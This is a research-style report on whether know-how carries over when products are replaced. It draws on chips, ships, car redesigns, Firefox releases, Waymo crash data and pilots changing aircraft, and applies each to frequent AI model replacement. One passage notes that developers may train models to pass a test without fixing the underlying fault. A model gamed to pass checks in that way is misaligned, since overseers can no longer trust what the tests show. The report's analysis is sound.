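When a factory starts making a new memory chip, 90% of its output may be faulty, and this can fall below 10% as the factory gains experience. Studies disagree about how much that experience helps with the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of one type of memory chip between 1974 and 1992. They found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of output, but that experience with one generation helped little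 with the next. The effect was marginally significant in two generations and absent in the other five. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied a different type of memory chip and called learning between generations "pervasive".

One possible explanation for weak carry-over is that part of the learning goes into the photomasks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. Improving a mask often raises the share of working chips considerably, but each mask serves only one product. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that chip makers improved through deliberate work on faults, not through production volume alone. It also reports that a company loses some know-how when it moves a new process out of the place where it developed it, because some lessons apply only there. A developer that perfects an AI model in its own test environment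 may have the same problem when customers start to use it.

Companies also learn from each other, though less. In Irwin and Klenow's data, a chip maker learned about three times as much from one more unit of its own output as from one more unit of another company's. It made no difference whether the other company was in the same country.

### When lower costs mean less safety

The Liberty ships also show why falling costs are a poor guide to safety. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker had risen impressively. Part of the increase was associated with heavier investment in equipment and with lower quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. On a chart of labour per ship, the whole increase would look like learning. The published version,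 Thompson (2001), confirms that the yards achieved some of the gain at the expense of quality.

The car plant's record is more encouraging, since its worst defects declined fastest. But learning curves are steepest where feedback is quick. An inspector can find a faulty headlight within minutes, while a weak hull may not crack until the ship is in a cold sea.

There is much less direct evidence on accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes later had fewer accidents than those whose causes had been similar. They argue that a varied record makes it harder to settle for a simple explanation, such as blaming the pilot. The benefit was mostly limited to specialist airlines. Airlines with more complex operations learned more from other companies' experience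 and from general improvements in technology.

If that result extends to designs, a developer that sees several models fail in different ways might learn more general lessons than one that watches a single model for years. It may well not extend, because the study compared causes of accidents, not successive aircraft types. The study does show that the number of flights or tasks is an incomplete measure of experience, since many repeats of one failure may teach less than a few different failures.

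Lester and McCabe (1993) compared nuclear reactors in the United States, where many utilities ran many different designs, with those in France, where a single utility ran a few standard ones. They found that operators learned more from other reactors of the same design than from those of different designs, and that standardisation helped the French plants perform better. This agrees with Downer's view that design stability makes experience useful. But Lester and McCabe measured how well the plants ran, and a plant that runs for most of the year can still be at risk of a rare disaster.

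Safety lessons may also fade for reasons unrelated to the product. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, by Liu and Triantis, describes a cycle in which an organisation turns its attention to safety after a serious error and then gradually loses interest. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how long the attention lasts. If the model is right, people become less attentive to safety during a long period without an accident.

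### Where an AI developer's know-how sits

Replacing an AI model is more like introducing a new car variant than adding a second shift, because the product changes while the staff and tools stay much the same. The car plant's results therefore do not justify assuming that know-how carries over to a new model just because the developer has written it down. It also matters whether the written material covers AI models in general or only one of them.

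Test suites are probably the best counterpart to the testing methods that helped the hardware company, because a developer can run the same tests on every version. But the developer may be tempted to train new models until they pass a test without fixing the underlying problem.

Good monitoring, by contrast, may shorten the early period of trouble more than it lowers the initial accident rate, because it does not stop a new model from having faults. The car plant's system for recording defects was already running when Model 2 arrived. Model 2 still had defects at first, but the plant brought them down to Model 1's level within four weeks. OpenAI's monitoring of o4-mini also caught the fault soon after release.

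It is harder to say whether training data transfer between models. A developer can train a new model on examples of an old model's mistakes, but it has to repeat the training for each correction, and the new model may learn something slightly different from the same examples. A correction that exists only in the old model's weights is more like an improved photomask, which is useless once the factory stops making that chip.

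Staff know things that nobody has recorded in a test or a document, such as which warning signs were harmless and why the team rejected an obvious fix. The car plant managed well with new workers partly because earlier ones had already found the problems and the plant had a system for acting on them. A developer whose safety knowledge is mostly in the heads of a few researchers would be more like Lockheed during its layoffs. Fast replacement adds to the risk of losing that knowledge if people move on to the next model before recording what they learned from the last.

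Lockheed's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much experience a developer could lose. Suppose it forgets 4% of its experience a month and replaces its model every two months, about as often as Anthropic has launched a new Opus. After a year, forgetting alone leaves 61% of the original experience. If each of the six replacements also makes a fresh 30% of what remains obsolete, only 7% is left. If instead the same 70% applies to every version, the first replacement makes everything specific to the old model obsolete, later replacements make no more of the original experience obsolete, and 43% is left after a year.

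The first case is more plausible for knowledge of a particular model's quirks, and the second for tests and monitoring, which developers keep from one version to the next. The difference between 7% and 43% comes entirely from whether each replacement makes the same kind of know-how obsolete or a new part of it. Benkard could not have measured this, because Lockheed made only one substantial change to the L-1011.

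## Defects and recalls in the first model year of new cars

One Lockheed variant is too few to show whether new products usually start badly. Carmakers introduce enough new models to check. They typically redesign each model every five to seven years, and J.D. Power, a market research company that surveys car owners, counted 27 new models in the 2022 model year.

### What counts as a new car

A car's platform is its underlying structure, which a manufacturer often uses for several models. A redesign usually keeps the model's name but changes the body, and may also include a new engine, transmission or platform. Between redesigns, manufacturers sell carryover models, which change little from year to year. In aviation terms, a car on a new platform is closest to a new type, and a redesign on an old platform is closest to a derivative.

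*JD Power Reports Initial Quality Problems Increase as Automakers Struggle to Launch* (J.D. Power, 2014) defines newly launched vehicles as those that are completely new or have had a major redesign, and carryover vehicles as those without significant changes. Its averages for newly launched vehicles therefore combine changes of very different sizes.

### How large the penalty is

J.D. Power surveys new-car buyers after 90 days of ownership and, in a separate study, owners after three years. The table gives problems per 100 cars. The 2010 and 2011 figures come from Quality Digest (2011). The 2025 figures come from J.D. Power's *Fewer Physical Vehicle Controls and More Problematic Touchscreen Make Infotainment System* (2025) and from the three-year study (J.D. Power, 2025).

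| Survey year | Age of the cars | New or redesigned models | Carryover models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 90 days | 111 | 108 | 3% |
| 2011 | 90 days | 122 | 103 | 18% |
| 2025 | 90 days | 203 | 190 | 7% |
| 2025 | 3 years | 241 | 196 | 23% |

The two rows for 2025 cover different cars, so they do not show that the penalty grows with age. The 7% figure, based on 92,694 responses, is about one extra problem for every eight cars. Frank Hanley, who directs J.D. Power's car benchmarking, said that good and bad launches typically balance out, so 2025 was probably worse than usual. The 2026 edition, *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality, JD Power Finds*, gives no separate figure for launches.

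The trouble was widespread, so a few terrible cars do not explain these averages. Only two of the 18 launches in the 90-day survey had fewer problems than their segment's average, and only four of the 27 in the three-year study did. If half of all models beat their segment's average, the chance that at most four of 27 would do so is about 1 in 6,400. The true share may be lower than half, because in five segments of the 90-day survey J.D. Power found only one or two models as good as or better than the segment average. If the share is a third, the chance is still only about 3%.

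The penalty isn't universal. *Lexus, Porsche Top 2013 J.D. Power Dependability Study* (Cars.com, 2013) reports that among 2010 models at three years old, the new and redesigned ones had fewer problems than the carryover ones, for the first time in that study. J.D. Power attributed this to cars in general improving fast enough to outweigh any launch problems. If so, the measured penalty is the trouble that comes with a new design minus the benefit of a more modern one. That benefit can be large. Between 2025 and 2026, problems in the first 90 days fell from 192 to 175 per 100 cars, with better cupholders contributing the most. That 9% drop is larger than the launch penalty in 2025.

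Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products and accepts no advertising, asks its members about problems in the past 12 months in up to 20 areas, such as the engine, brakes and electronics. It turns the answers into a score from 1 to 100, giving more weight to serious faults. Its latest full results cover about 380,000 vehicles (Consumer Reports, 2025). In them, Jake Fisher, its head of car testing, says that new and redesigned models are "almost always the most problematic" in their first year.

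Older figures from Consumer Reports are less lopsided. *To Get the Most Reliable New Car, It Pays to Wait* reports that in 2019, 45% of new or redesigned models had below-average predicted reliability, 22% were average and 33% were above average. This is compatible with Fisher's statement, because a well-made car can be at its worst in its first year and still be more reliable than most others. The 45% is also partly a forecast, since Consumer Reports based its predictions for redesigned models on the brand's history, the previous generation and other models with the same components. Consumer Reports now gives no predicted rating to the first model year of a complete redesign, according to AutoGuide's *Toyota Tops In Reliability, Mazda Plummets, and Tesla Tries Harder*.

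### How long it lasts

Consumer Reports estimates that manufacturers need two to three years, and sometimes longer, to correct the problems of a redesign. The time varied greatly between two redesigns of the BMW X3. BMW redesigned the car for 2011 and did not work out the faults until the 2016 model, the sixth of that generation's seven model years. The next redesign, for 2018, also scored well below average, but BMW corrected its faults within a year, and the 2019 model scored above average. These scores are ratings rather than counts of faults, so they show which years were worse but not by how much.

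Several other redesigned cars follow the same pattern over different lengths of time. The Toyota and Mazda entries in the table come from Consumer Reports' *Who Makes the Most Reliable New Cars?*, and the Hyundai entry from RoadLoans' *Why all-new or newly redesigned doesn’t always mean a better car*.

| Model | Year of launch or redesign | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | 2016 | Poor, because of the transmission | Complaints more than halved for the 2017 model |
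| Honda Odyssey | 2018 | Several problems, mainly infotainment and power equipment | Problems persisted in the 2019 model |
| Toyota Tundra | 2022 | Still below average in the 2024 survey | Average for the 2026 model |
| Toyota Tacoma | 2024 | Below average | Above average a year later |
| Toyota Camry | 2025 | Score of 56 | Score of 74 a year later |
| Mazda CX-70 and CX-90 | New models | Below or well below average | No better in their second year |

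These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't give an average. But they suggest that owners' problems last much longer than the four weeks one new variant took to catch up at the plant Levitt and colleagues studied. This is probably because some faults appear only after months of driving.

The improvement also mostly benefits people who buy later. Consumer Reports rated the 2018 X3 well below average even though BMW had already fixed the design. Similarly, in J.D. Power's three-year figures, the 2022 launches were still clearly worse than other cars of the same age. When an AI developer withdraws a model version, that version's faults go out of use too, whereas a first-year car may stay on the road for more than a decade.

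### Why recall totals mislead

Recalls seem a better measure of safety than complaints about cupholders, because US law requires manufacturers to recall cars with safety defects. But the first model year of a generation is always the oldest, so it has had the most time to be recalled. Suppose every model year, including the first, averages one recall every two years. Five years after the launch, the first model year will have had an average of 2.5 recalls, and one that has been on the road for a year will have had 0.5. Comparing these totals would make the first model year look five times as defective, even though both have the same recall rate. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by comparing the incidents recorded for a model released last year with those for one released last week.

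A fair test would compare recalls of cars at the same age, before and after a redesign. Nobody seems to have published a peer-reviewed study that does this.

Even that test would have a flaw, because cars are recalled only after someone finds the defect. A manufacturer that investigates complaints quickly may recall more cars in their first year than one that overlooks the same fault. The number of vehicles recalled also depends on how many the company has sold. In November 2026 Honda recalled more than 630,000 vehicles with faulty power steering and more than 810,000 with Takata airbags that could burst. Less than two weeks after the second recall, Wang (2026) reported in *2027年最可靠汽車品牌排行榜出爐* that Honda had come first in Consumer Reports' new ranking of brands by reliability. Both records can be accurate, because a rare but dangerous defect hardly affects what the average owner reports. The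 propellant in Takata's airbags can also take years to deteriorate, so no survey of new cars would have revealed that defect.

### New designs and new features

Redesigns often add features, which may cause some of the extra problems in first-year models. CarAdvice's *2014 JD Power Initial Quality Study* (2014) reports that the problems with newly launched cars in J.D. Power's 2014 survey mainly involved voice recognition, Bluetooth pairing and audio. RoadLoans reports that owners of first-year models in Consumer Reports' 2017 survey had twice as many complaints about in-car electronics as owners of unchanged models.

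The pickup maker Ram redesigned two models for 2019. Consumer Reports (2020) rated the 1500 below average because of faulty screens, gauges, headlights and engine computers, but rated the heavier 2500 well above average. A redesign alone therefore doesn't necessarily cause trouble, and the electronics could account for much of the difference. Consumer Reports' *Car Reliability Survey 2016* (2016) similarly found that Fords and Hondas with simpler infotainment or proven transmissions did far better than the brands' other models.

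Infotainment problems do not account for all the extra trouble with first-year models. In the 2025 three-year study, carryover models did better in all nine categories that J.D. Power measures. The faults in the Tucson's transmission and in the batteries and motors of Mazda's plug-in hybrids were also hardware problems.

Infotainment faults are also common in older cars. They made up 42.6 of the 192 problems per 100 cars in the 2025 survey of new cars. In the 2026 study of three-year-old cars, they made up 56.7 of 204, according to Used Car News' *Study Names Most Dependable Auto Brand* (2026). Infotainment was the only category that got worse in the 2026 survey of new cars, and the largest increase was in problems connecting to Android Auto and Apple CarPlay. Since these connections depend on the phone as well as the car, an update to the phone's software can cause a fault in a car that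 hasn't changed.

Electric cars help to separate the effects of new technology from those of complexity. Consumer Reports tracks up to 12 trouble areas in an electric car, 17 in a petrol car and 19 in a hybrid. Yet electric cars and plug-in hybrids have about 80% more problems than petrol cars on average, while ordinary hybrids have about 15% fewer. Manufacturers such as Toyota have had many years to improve their hybrids. Who makes the cars also matters, because new carmakers such as Rivian and Lucid sell only electric cars, while experienced companies sell most of the hybrids.

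The size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. In J.D. Power's 2025 survey of new cars, electric cars had only 15% more problems than petrol cars, and plug-in hybrids 29% more. Cars.com's *2024 J.D. Power Initial Quality Study Now Incorporates Repair Visits* (2024) criticises J.D. Power for counting a confusing menu as a problem alongside a broken part. The survey has included repair visits since 2024. In 2025, newly launched models needed fewer repair visits than carryover models, even though their owners reported more problems. Many of the extra problems were therefore probably annoyances that a dealer could not repair or that owners thought too minor for a visit.

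Early buyers may also differ from later ones. In a 2011 J.D. Power survey of 73,000 owners, people liked new and redesigned models more than unchanged ones, according to Cars.com's *Study* (2011). Enthusiastic owners may forgive small faults, and surveys would then understate how many more defects first-year cars have. They may also try every feature and find more to complain about. The surveys don't show which effect is stronger.

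### When most parts carry over

Nobody seems to have measured how the first-year drop in reliability varies with the share of parts a manufacturer keeps from the old model, so the evidence comes from comparing cases. Consumer Reports credits the reliability of Toyota, Lexus and Subaru partly to shared components and small, cautious changes. The redesigned Toyota Avalon and Lexus ES were both well above average in their first year, 2019. But these companies may just build cars well, so comparisons within one brand are more informative. After Toyota gave the Tundra a new platform and new engines, the truck took about four years to reach an average rating. Mazda's older models score average or better, but the CX-70 and CX-90, which have a new platform, engine and transmission, have done badly for two years.

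Honda's Prologue is perhaps the most useful comparison for AI. It is sold under a reliable brand, but Honda built it with General Motors on GM's Ultium electric platform. It scores below average, as do several of GM's own cars on that platform. Users could likewise trust a new AI model inside a familiar app because of the app's name.

Updates short of a full redesign can also cause trouble. Hyundai's Sonata Hybrid and the Ram 1500 both had early problems after such updates.

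Some statistical evidence on single parts comes from *Does component sharing help or hurt reliability?* (Ramdas and Randall, 2008), which used US government complaint records covering 56 rotor designs and 693 reported failures to estimate how long front brake rotors lasted on Ford vehicles. Rotors became more reliable as Ford gained experience with them, but those designed for one model were more reliable than those designed for several. Experience helped most when Ford gained it on a single model, according to London Business School's summary of the research, which has the same title. One reason is that cars differ in weight, top speed and stopping distance, so a rotor that works well on one may suit another less well.

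The study covers only one part from one manufacturer, and not every owner with a bad brake complains to the government. Still, it suggests that a proven part becomes less reliable when it is carried over into a car that has otherwise changed.

A carried-over part also brings its faults with it. Hyundai, Kia and Genesis use the same charging control unit in their electric cars. Owners of the Hyundai Ioniq 5 and Kia EV6 had reported trouble with it for several years, and in the 2025 survey owners of the Genesis GV60 and Hyundai Ioniq 6 did too. The companies had plenty of service experience with the unit by then, but the other models would remain at risk until someone used that experience to correct the fault.

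## Whether frequent software releases improve reliability

Carmakers usually wait years between redesigns, while many software companies release a new version every few weeks. Many engineers believe that software becomes more reliable when its developers release it more often. But if what people learned from one version did not apply to the next, frequently released software would never get past its early faults.

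### Small changes and short use

Suppose each change to a program has a 1% chance of adding a fault. A release with 10 changes has about a 10% chance of containing a fault, and if one appears, engineers have only 10 changes to check. A release with 300 changes has a 95% chance of containing at least one fault and contains three on average, and their effects may be hard to tell apart. Developers who split the 300 changes into 30 small releases add just as many faults, but can trace and undo each one more easily.

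Frequent releases may also make developers more willing to hold back features that aren't ready. If the next release is a year away, they are tempted to squeeze them in. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post about the Firefox browser, reports that releasing every six weeks eased this pressure and allowed earlier security reviews. Mozilla, the non-profit that develops Firefox, likewise argued that small, frequent releases improve quality.

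The main drawback of frequent releases is that testers and users have less time with each version. If a faster schedule also leads developers to make more changes in total, they will probably add more faults.

How much the lost time matters depends on how often faults show up in use. Edward Adams, a researcher at IBM, studied this in the company's large software products in 1984. He assumed that each defect caused problems at random but at its own rate, and found that the rates differed enormously. Littlewood and Strigini drew on his data for their figure that about a third of faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of running time.

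IBM's customers could install fixes before a defect had caused them any trouble. Adams found that most of the benefit came from removing a fairly small number of frequent defects, which people discovered early in a program's life. Once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait until a defect caused a problem before installing the fix. Installing fixes takes work, and the fixes sometimes contain errors.

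Widely used software now gets enough use within days to expose its frequent faults, so six weeks is long enough to find them. Most rare faults stay hidden and carry over to the next version with the code that contains them.

### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Firefox switched from roughly yearly major versions to six-week releases in 2011. Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, compared versions from before and after the switch, using the reports that Firefox sends automatically when it crashes. (This is Bram Adams, not the IBM researcher.)

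| Measure | Traditional releases | Rapid releases |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between major versions | 52 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug found after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of bugs found after release that developers fixed | At least half, for almost all versions | Less than half, for every version |

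The two groups did not differ significantly in crashes per day or in the number of crash-related bugs people reported per day after a release. This is weaker evidence of equal reliability than it sounds, because Khomh and colleagues did not know how many hours people had spent using each version. Even an unreliable version will have few crashes if few people use it.

The shorter running time before a crash is also hard to interpret. The measure covers only sessions that ended in a crash, so it doesn't show how often Firefox crashed per hour of use. One of the two Mozilla engineers who commented on the results thought the drop came largely from major changes in Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule.

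After Firefox moved to rapid releases, developers fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller share of them. One engineer said they now postponed harder bugs to later releases. This would lower the median repair time even if developers worked no faster, because it would exclude the slow repairs. Mozilla also had more active developers after the switch, an average of 227 a month compared with 145 before. Khomh and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Firefox, still on its old schedule, fixed bugs a median of 16 days faster than Google's Chrome, which had always released rapidly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

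Although releases came every six weeks, new code spent at least 18 weeks in three successive test editions, each meant to have about ten times as many users as the one before. One of the engineers put the actual numbers at 25,000 users for the first edition and 1.2 million for the last, and said that rapid releases would have been impossible without them. A company can therefore release often and still give each version a lot of use before most customers get it.

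Manual testing suffered more. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests of Firefox. Khomh and colleagues, describing an earlier stage of this work, report that the number of volunteer testers fell from more than a thousand to thirty. Those who remained ran a narrower set of tests on fewer kinds of computer, though they tested these more thoroughly.

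Overall, the Firefox data show no large gain or loss in reliability, and no obvious disaster, after Mozilla began releasing new versions of its browser about nine times as often.

### Security flaws in old and new code

Researchers can measure how many security flaws come from old code and how many from new code by tracing each flaw through successive versions of a program. Ozment and Schechter did this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They followed 15 releases over seven and a half years and found 140 flaws.

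Of these, 87, or 62%, were already in the first version they studied. At least 61% of the lines in the last version also dated from then, so the figure doesn't suggest that the original code was especially bad. People reported 58 of the original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, so the old code seemed to become safer with age. But it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws reported during the study.

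Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how much effort people put into finding vulnerabilities, so people losing interest in the old code could also explain part of the decline. Still, 15 releases did not reset OpenBSD's service experience, because its developers left most of the code unchanged.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox under rapid release. In both programs, the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time, but the number per line of newly written code varied without a clear trend. The developers were removing old flaws without reliably getting better at avoiding new ones. The latest versions may also look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws. Half of the Firefox flaws lasted more than 308 days, or about seven six-week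 release cycles, before Mozilla released a fix.

Mozilla also offers an edition of Firefox for organisations that want fewer changes. It keeps the same features for about a year and receives little except security fixes. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared this slow edition with the rapid one. Because both were in use at the same time, the comparison is better than one between Firefox before and after 2011.

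On average, each rapid version added 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, while a typical update to the slow edition added about 4,700. Yet 465 disclosed flaws affected the rapid edition, and 420 of these also affected the slow one. An organisation that turned down new features for a year avoided only about a tenth of the known flaws.

This is fewer flaws than the amount of new code would suggest. About 10% of the rapid edition's code changed every six weeks. If each round of changes fell on the code at random, slightly more than a quarter of the rapid edition would have differed from the slow one, on average over a year. If old and new code were also equally bad and people had searched them equally well, about a quarter of the rapid edition's flaws should have been in the newer code.

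Clark and colleagues argue that attackers need time to learn new code. As evidence, they report that fewer than half of the flaws in code written since the switch were found while the version that introduced them was still current. But this delay also means that the study probably missed many flaws in the newest code.

They also conclude that rapid releases did not speed up the disclosure of flaws, although the average number disclosed rose from 22 per six weeks before the switch to 30 after it. Counts for individual six-week periods ranged from 0 to 76, so the rise could be due to chance (a t-test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.1), but the data are also compatible with a substantial increase.

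### The quiet period after a release

The idea that attackers need time comes from an earlier study, *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010), which examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. For each release, it compared the time until the first publicly known exploitable flaw with the time from that flaw to the second. The first interval was longer in 62% of cases. The median time to the first flaw was 110 days.

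If flaws came to light at a constant rate, the first interval would be longer about half the time. The effect would therefore be real but modest if the releases were independent, which they aren't fully, because 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions and one flaw could end the quiet period of several releases. Some releases also contained flaws that were already public. When Clark and colleagues accounted for these flaws, the median fell to 83 days and the first interval was typically no longer than the second.

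Such a quiet period is the reverse of an accident hump. Accidental faults harm people as soon as the right conditions arise, but an attacker first has to find a flaw and learn how to exploit it. Frequent replacement might therefore offer some protection against attackers while exposing users to more accidental faults. The protection is weaker when a new version reuses old code, because attackers can apply what they already know. Similarly, replacing an AI model would offer little protection if the new model shared its predecessor's weaknesses.

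### What software teams report

Firefox and OpenBSD are only two programs, but DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys thousands of software professionals about how often their teams release and how often a release goes wrong. In its 2024 report, teams that could release whenever they wanted said that about 5% of their releases caused a failure they had to repair, compared with 40% for teams that released less than once a month.

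Among the middle groups, teams that released between once a day and once a week reported a failure rate of 20%, compared with 10% for teams that released between once a week and once a month. DORA had also formed the groups partly by failure rate, so some of the contrast between the best and worst groups results from the grouping itself.

The 2024 report also estimated that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with releases that were 7.2% less stable and a 1.5% decrease in how much the team delivered. DORA suggested that AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, so each change is larger. In the 2025 survey, teams that used more AI delivered more, but their releases were still less stable.

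This evidence comes from surveys in which people describe their own teams. A team with good monitoring may notice failures that another misses, and well-run teams may release often because their software is already reliable. The surveys therefore can't show whether a badly run team would benefit from releasing more often. If DORA is right about AI, a team could release more often and still lose the advantage of small changes.

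### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

Hardly any software has a measurable accident rate, as airliners do, because few companies publish both the number of accidents and how much their software is used. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes both. Its driving system relies heavily on machine learning, and its engineers update it often, so it is probably the closest existing parallel to a frequently replaced AI model.

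Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human at the wheel in five areas by the end of June 2026. Phoenix had the most, with 92 million, and Atlanta the fewest, with 8.6 million. Waymo compares its cars' crashes, whoever was at fault, with its estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The figures for 170 million miles come from an earlier Waymo update, and those for 220 million come from Waymo (2026).

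| Miles covered | Crashes with serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers | Crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer |
| 220 million (through March 2026) | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million (through June 2026) | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

Waymo's latest estimate is that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies three crashes compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, even if the human estimate is exactly right. Waymo's cars have been much safer than human drivers by this measure, but how much safer is uncertain.

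The rise from 92% to 95% may be due to chance rather than learning. If human drivers' crash rate per mile was the same throughout, all three rows imply about three serious crashes, which means Waymo drove the last 101 million miles without another. At its earlier rate, it would have had 1.8 more on average, with about a 17% chance of having none.

Airbag crashes are more informative because there are more of them. Waymo had 357 fewer than expected, which implies about 78 crashes where human drivers would have had 435. It had 83% fewer than human drivers over the first 170 million miles and, under the same assumption, about 80% fewer over the last 101 million. So there is no clear sign that its cars became safer or more dangerous relative to human drivers. The estimate is rough, partly because Waymo's mix of cities changed.

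### What the pooled miles can hide

Waymo's release notes (2025) list data files going back to September 2020. Since then, the company has changed its software many times and moved from Chrysler minivans to Jaguar electric cars with different sensors. Its headline figures combine data from all of these software versions and vehicles.

Such pooling is reasonable for measuring how dangerous Waymo's cars have been on average, because the people around them faced that average risk. It is less suitable for judging the version now on the road, which requires a reason to believe that updates have not made serious crashes more likely (see the methods for combining old and new evidence in the theory section). The steady rate of airbag crashes gives some support for that belief. The fleet's growth also helps, because more than a third of all the miles come from roughly the last six months and only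 a small share come from the old minivans.

However, a short hump after each software update could easily go unnoticed in the total. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week at the time of the 170-million-mile update, so it would expect about one airbag crash a week. If a faulty software update tripled the rate for its first week, Waymo would expect three or four crashes that week. That would not stand out, because an ordinary week has three or more about one time in nine, and the two or so extra crashes would hardly change a total of 78.

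Serious crashes are too rare to be used to judge a single software version. Waymo has had about one per 90 million miles, or one every five months at 4 million miles a week. Its engineers can learn sooner from minor collisions and near misses, but these are only a partial guide to the worst crashes.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This makes it harder to predict how the cars would perform elsewhere, but it also makes it more reasonable to pool data from old and new software versions, because both drove on similar roads.

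### Why a new model is more than a patch

A software patch changes only particular lines of code, so Ozment and Schechter could find the release in which each OpenBSD flaw first appeared. When developers train a new AI model from scratch, every weight is new. Further training of an existing model can slightly alter most of its weights, and nobody can read those alterations as they would read the changes in a patch.

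Replacing an AI model largely loses the main advantage of small software releases. If a new model behaves badly, its engineers can't easily check the changes one by one, because testing each change to the training data or method may require another round of training. They also usually can't remove a bad change from the finished weights and keep the good ones, so they have to go back to the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, add a filter, or train the model again.

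The difference is one of degree, because patches can also have distant effects. Clark and colleagues cite an estimate that changing a random file in Firefox affects, on average, eight other files directly and more than 1,500 indirectly. A little extra training, meanwhile, may barely change a model's behaviour. The number of changed lines or weights is therefore a poor measure of how much experience with the old version still applies, so developers have to compare how the two versions behave.

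Waymo's record suggests that engineers can keep changing a learned system without an obvious increase in crashes, at least while its task stays much the same. But developers of general AI models often change the tasks as well. Even if they release a new model every two months, each release may change more than one of Mozilla's old yearly releases did.

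## Experiments on users whose system changes

Users' knowledge of an old version can mislead them when a new release changes more than they realise. People who use a system regularly form a mental model of what it does and when it fails. For example, an accountant who has found that a chatbot summarises contracts well but gets dates wrong may check only the dates. If the next version gets every date right but sometimes leaves out a clause, she will go on checking dates and miss the omission. More mistakes may then get past her, even if the new version makes fewer.

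### When old habits get in the way

Psychologists call it negative transfer when habits learned on an old task make people worse at a new one. In a typical laboratory test, people learn to answer one nonsense syllable with another. This practice helps if they later have to give the same answer to a similar-looking syllable, makes little difference if the new syllables look nothing like the old ones, and does the most harm if they have to give a different answer to the same syllable. The harm is easy to miss because people also get better at learning lists in general, so their scores can rise even while they keep giving old answers by mistake.

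PRISM Solutions' research brief on flight safety, *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014), quotes at length from a study of airline pilots by Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens. They describe the same danger in cockpits, where two aircraft may look alike but similar actions have very different consequences. Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* gives an example from a fleet of six business jets. On a standard display, a pointer to the right of the artificial horizon shows whether the aircraft is above or below its approach path. Five of the six jets had that pointer on the left, and four of those five had a pointer on the right that showed whether the aircraft was too fast or too slow. A pilot who looked to the right out of habit could mistake the speed pointer for the approach path pointer.

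Stories like this are common, but Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, found only about a dozen recent studies of negative transfer, most of them in laboratories. They therefore interviewed ten training experts, mainly from airlines. The experts thought that pilots moving to another aircraft may need extra training to unlearn automatic habits, and that people return to old habits under stress, especially when something unexpected happens. But all ten agreed that their fields rarely measure the effects of training, so the interviews can't show how often this happens.

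### Pilots who change aircraft

Lyall and Wickens studied mixed-fleet flying, in which the same pilots operate two or more aircraft types or variants. Airlines usually let a pilot go up to about three months without flying one of the aircraft. They tested a worse case, in which pilots flew only one type for six months and then had to fly the other without a refresher. They concentrated on rare events, such as engine failures and abandoned landings, where they expected the most trouble.

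Lyall and Wickens found only a few examples of negative transfer, though more after the longer gap. Much of the trouble came from one difference in the procedures for an engine failure during take-off, which the airline could remove by using the same procedure on both aircraft. They used a more sensitive test than usual and noted that conventional statistics would have hidden many of the differences, so an overly strict standard doesn't explain the low count. But the two aircraft came from the same manufacturer and had much in common. In *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, a related study of the Boeing 767-400 and 777, Lyall and New (2005) first sorted the differences by how serious a pilot's mistake could be, then tested those that could be critical.

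A change of manufacturer can be harder. The captain of the Asiana 777 that crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had nearly 10,000 flying hours, but for about a decade before his 777 training he had flown only A320s, whose automatic throttle works differently. Investigators were looking into whether his training for the move had been adequate, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by PRISM Solutions. He was new to the 777, which was itself an established type. The FAA's safety team, quoted in Midwest Flyer, considers a pilot's first 50 to 100 hours in a new type particularly dangerous, especially without formal transition training.

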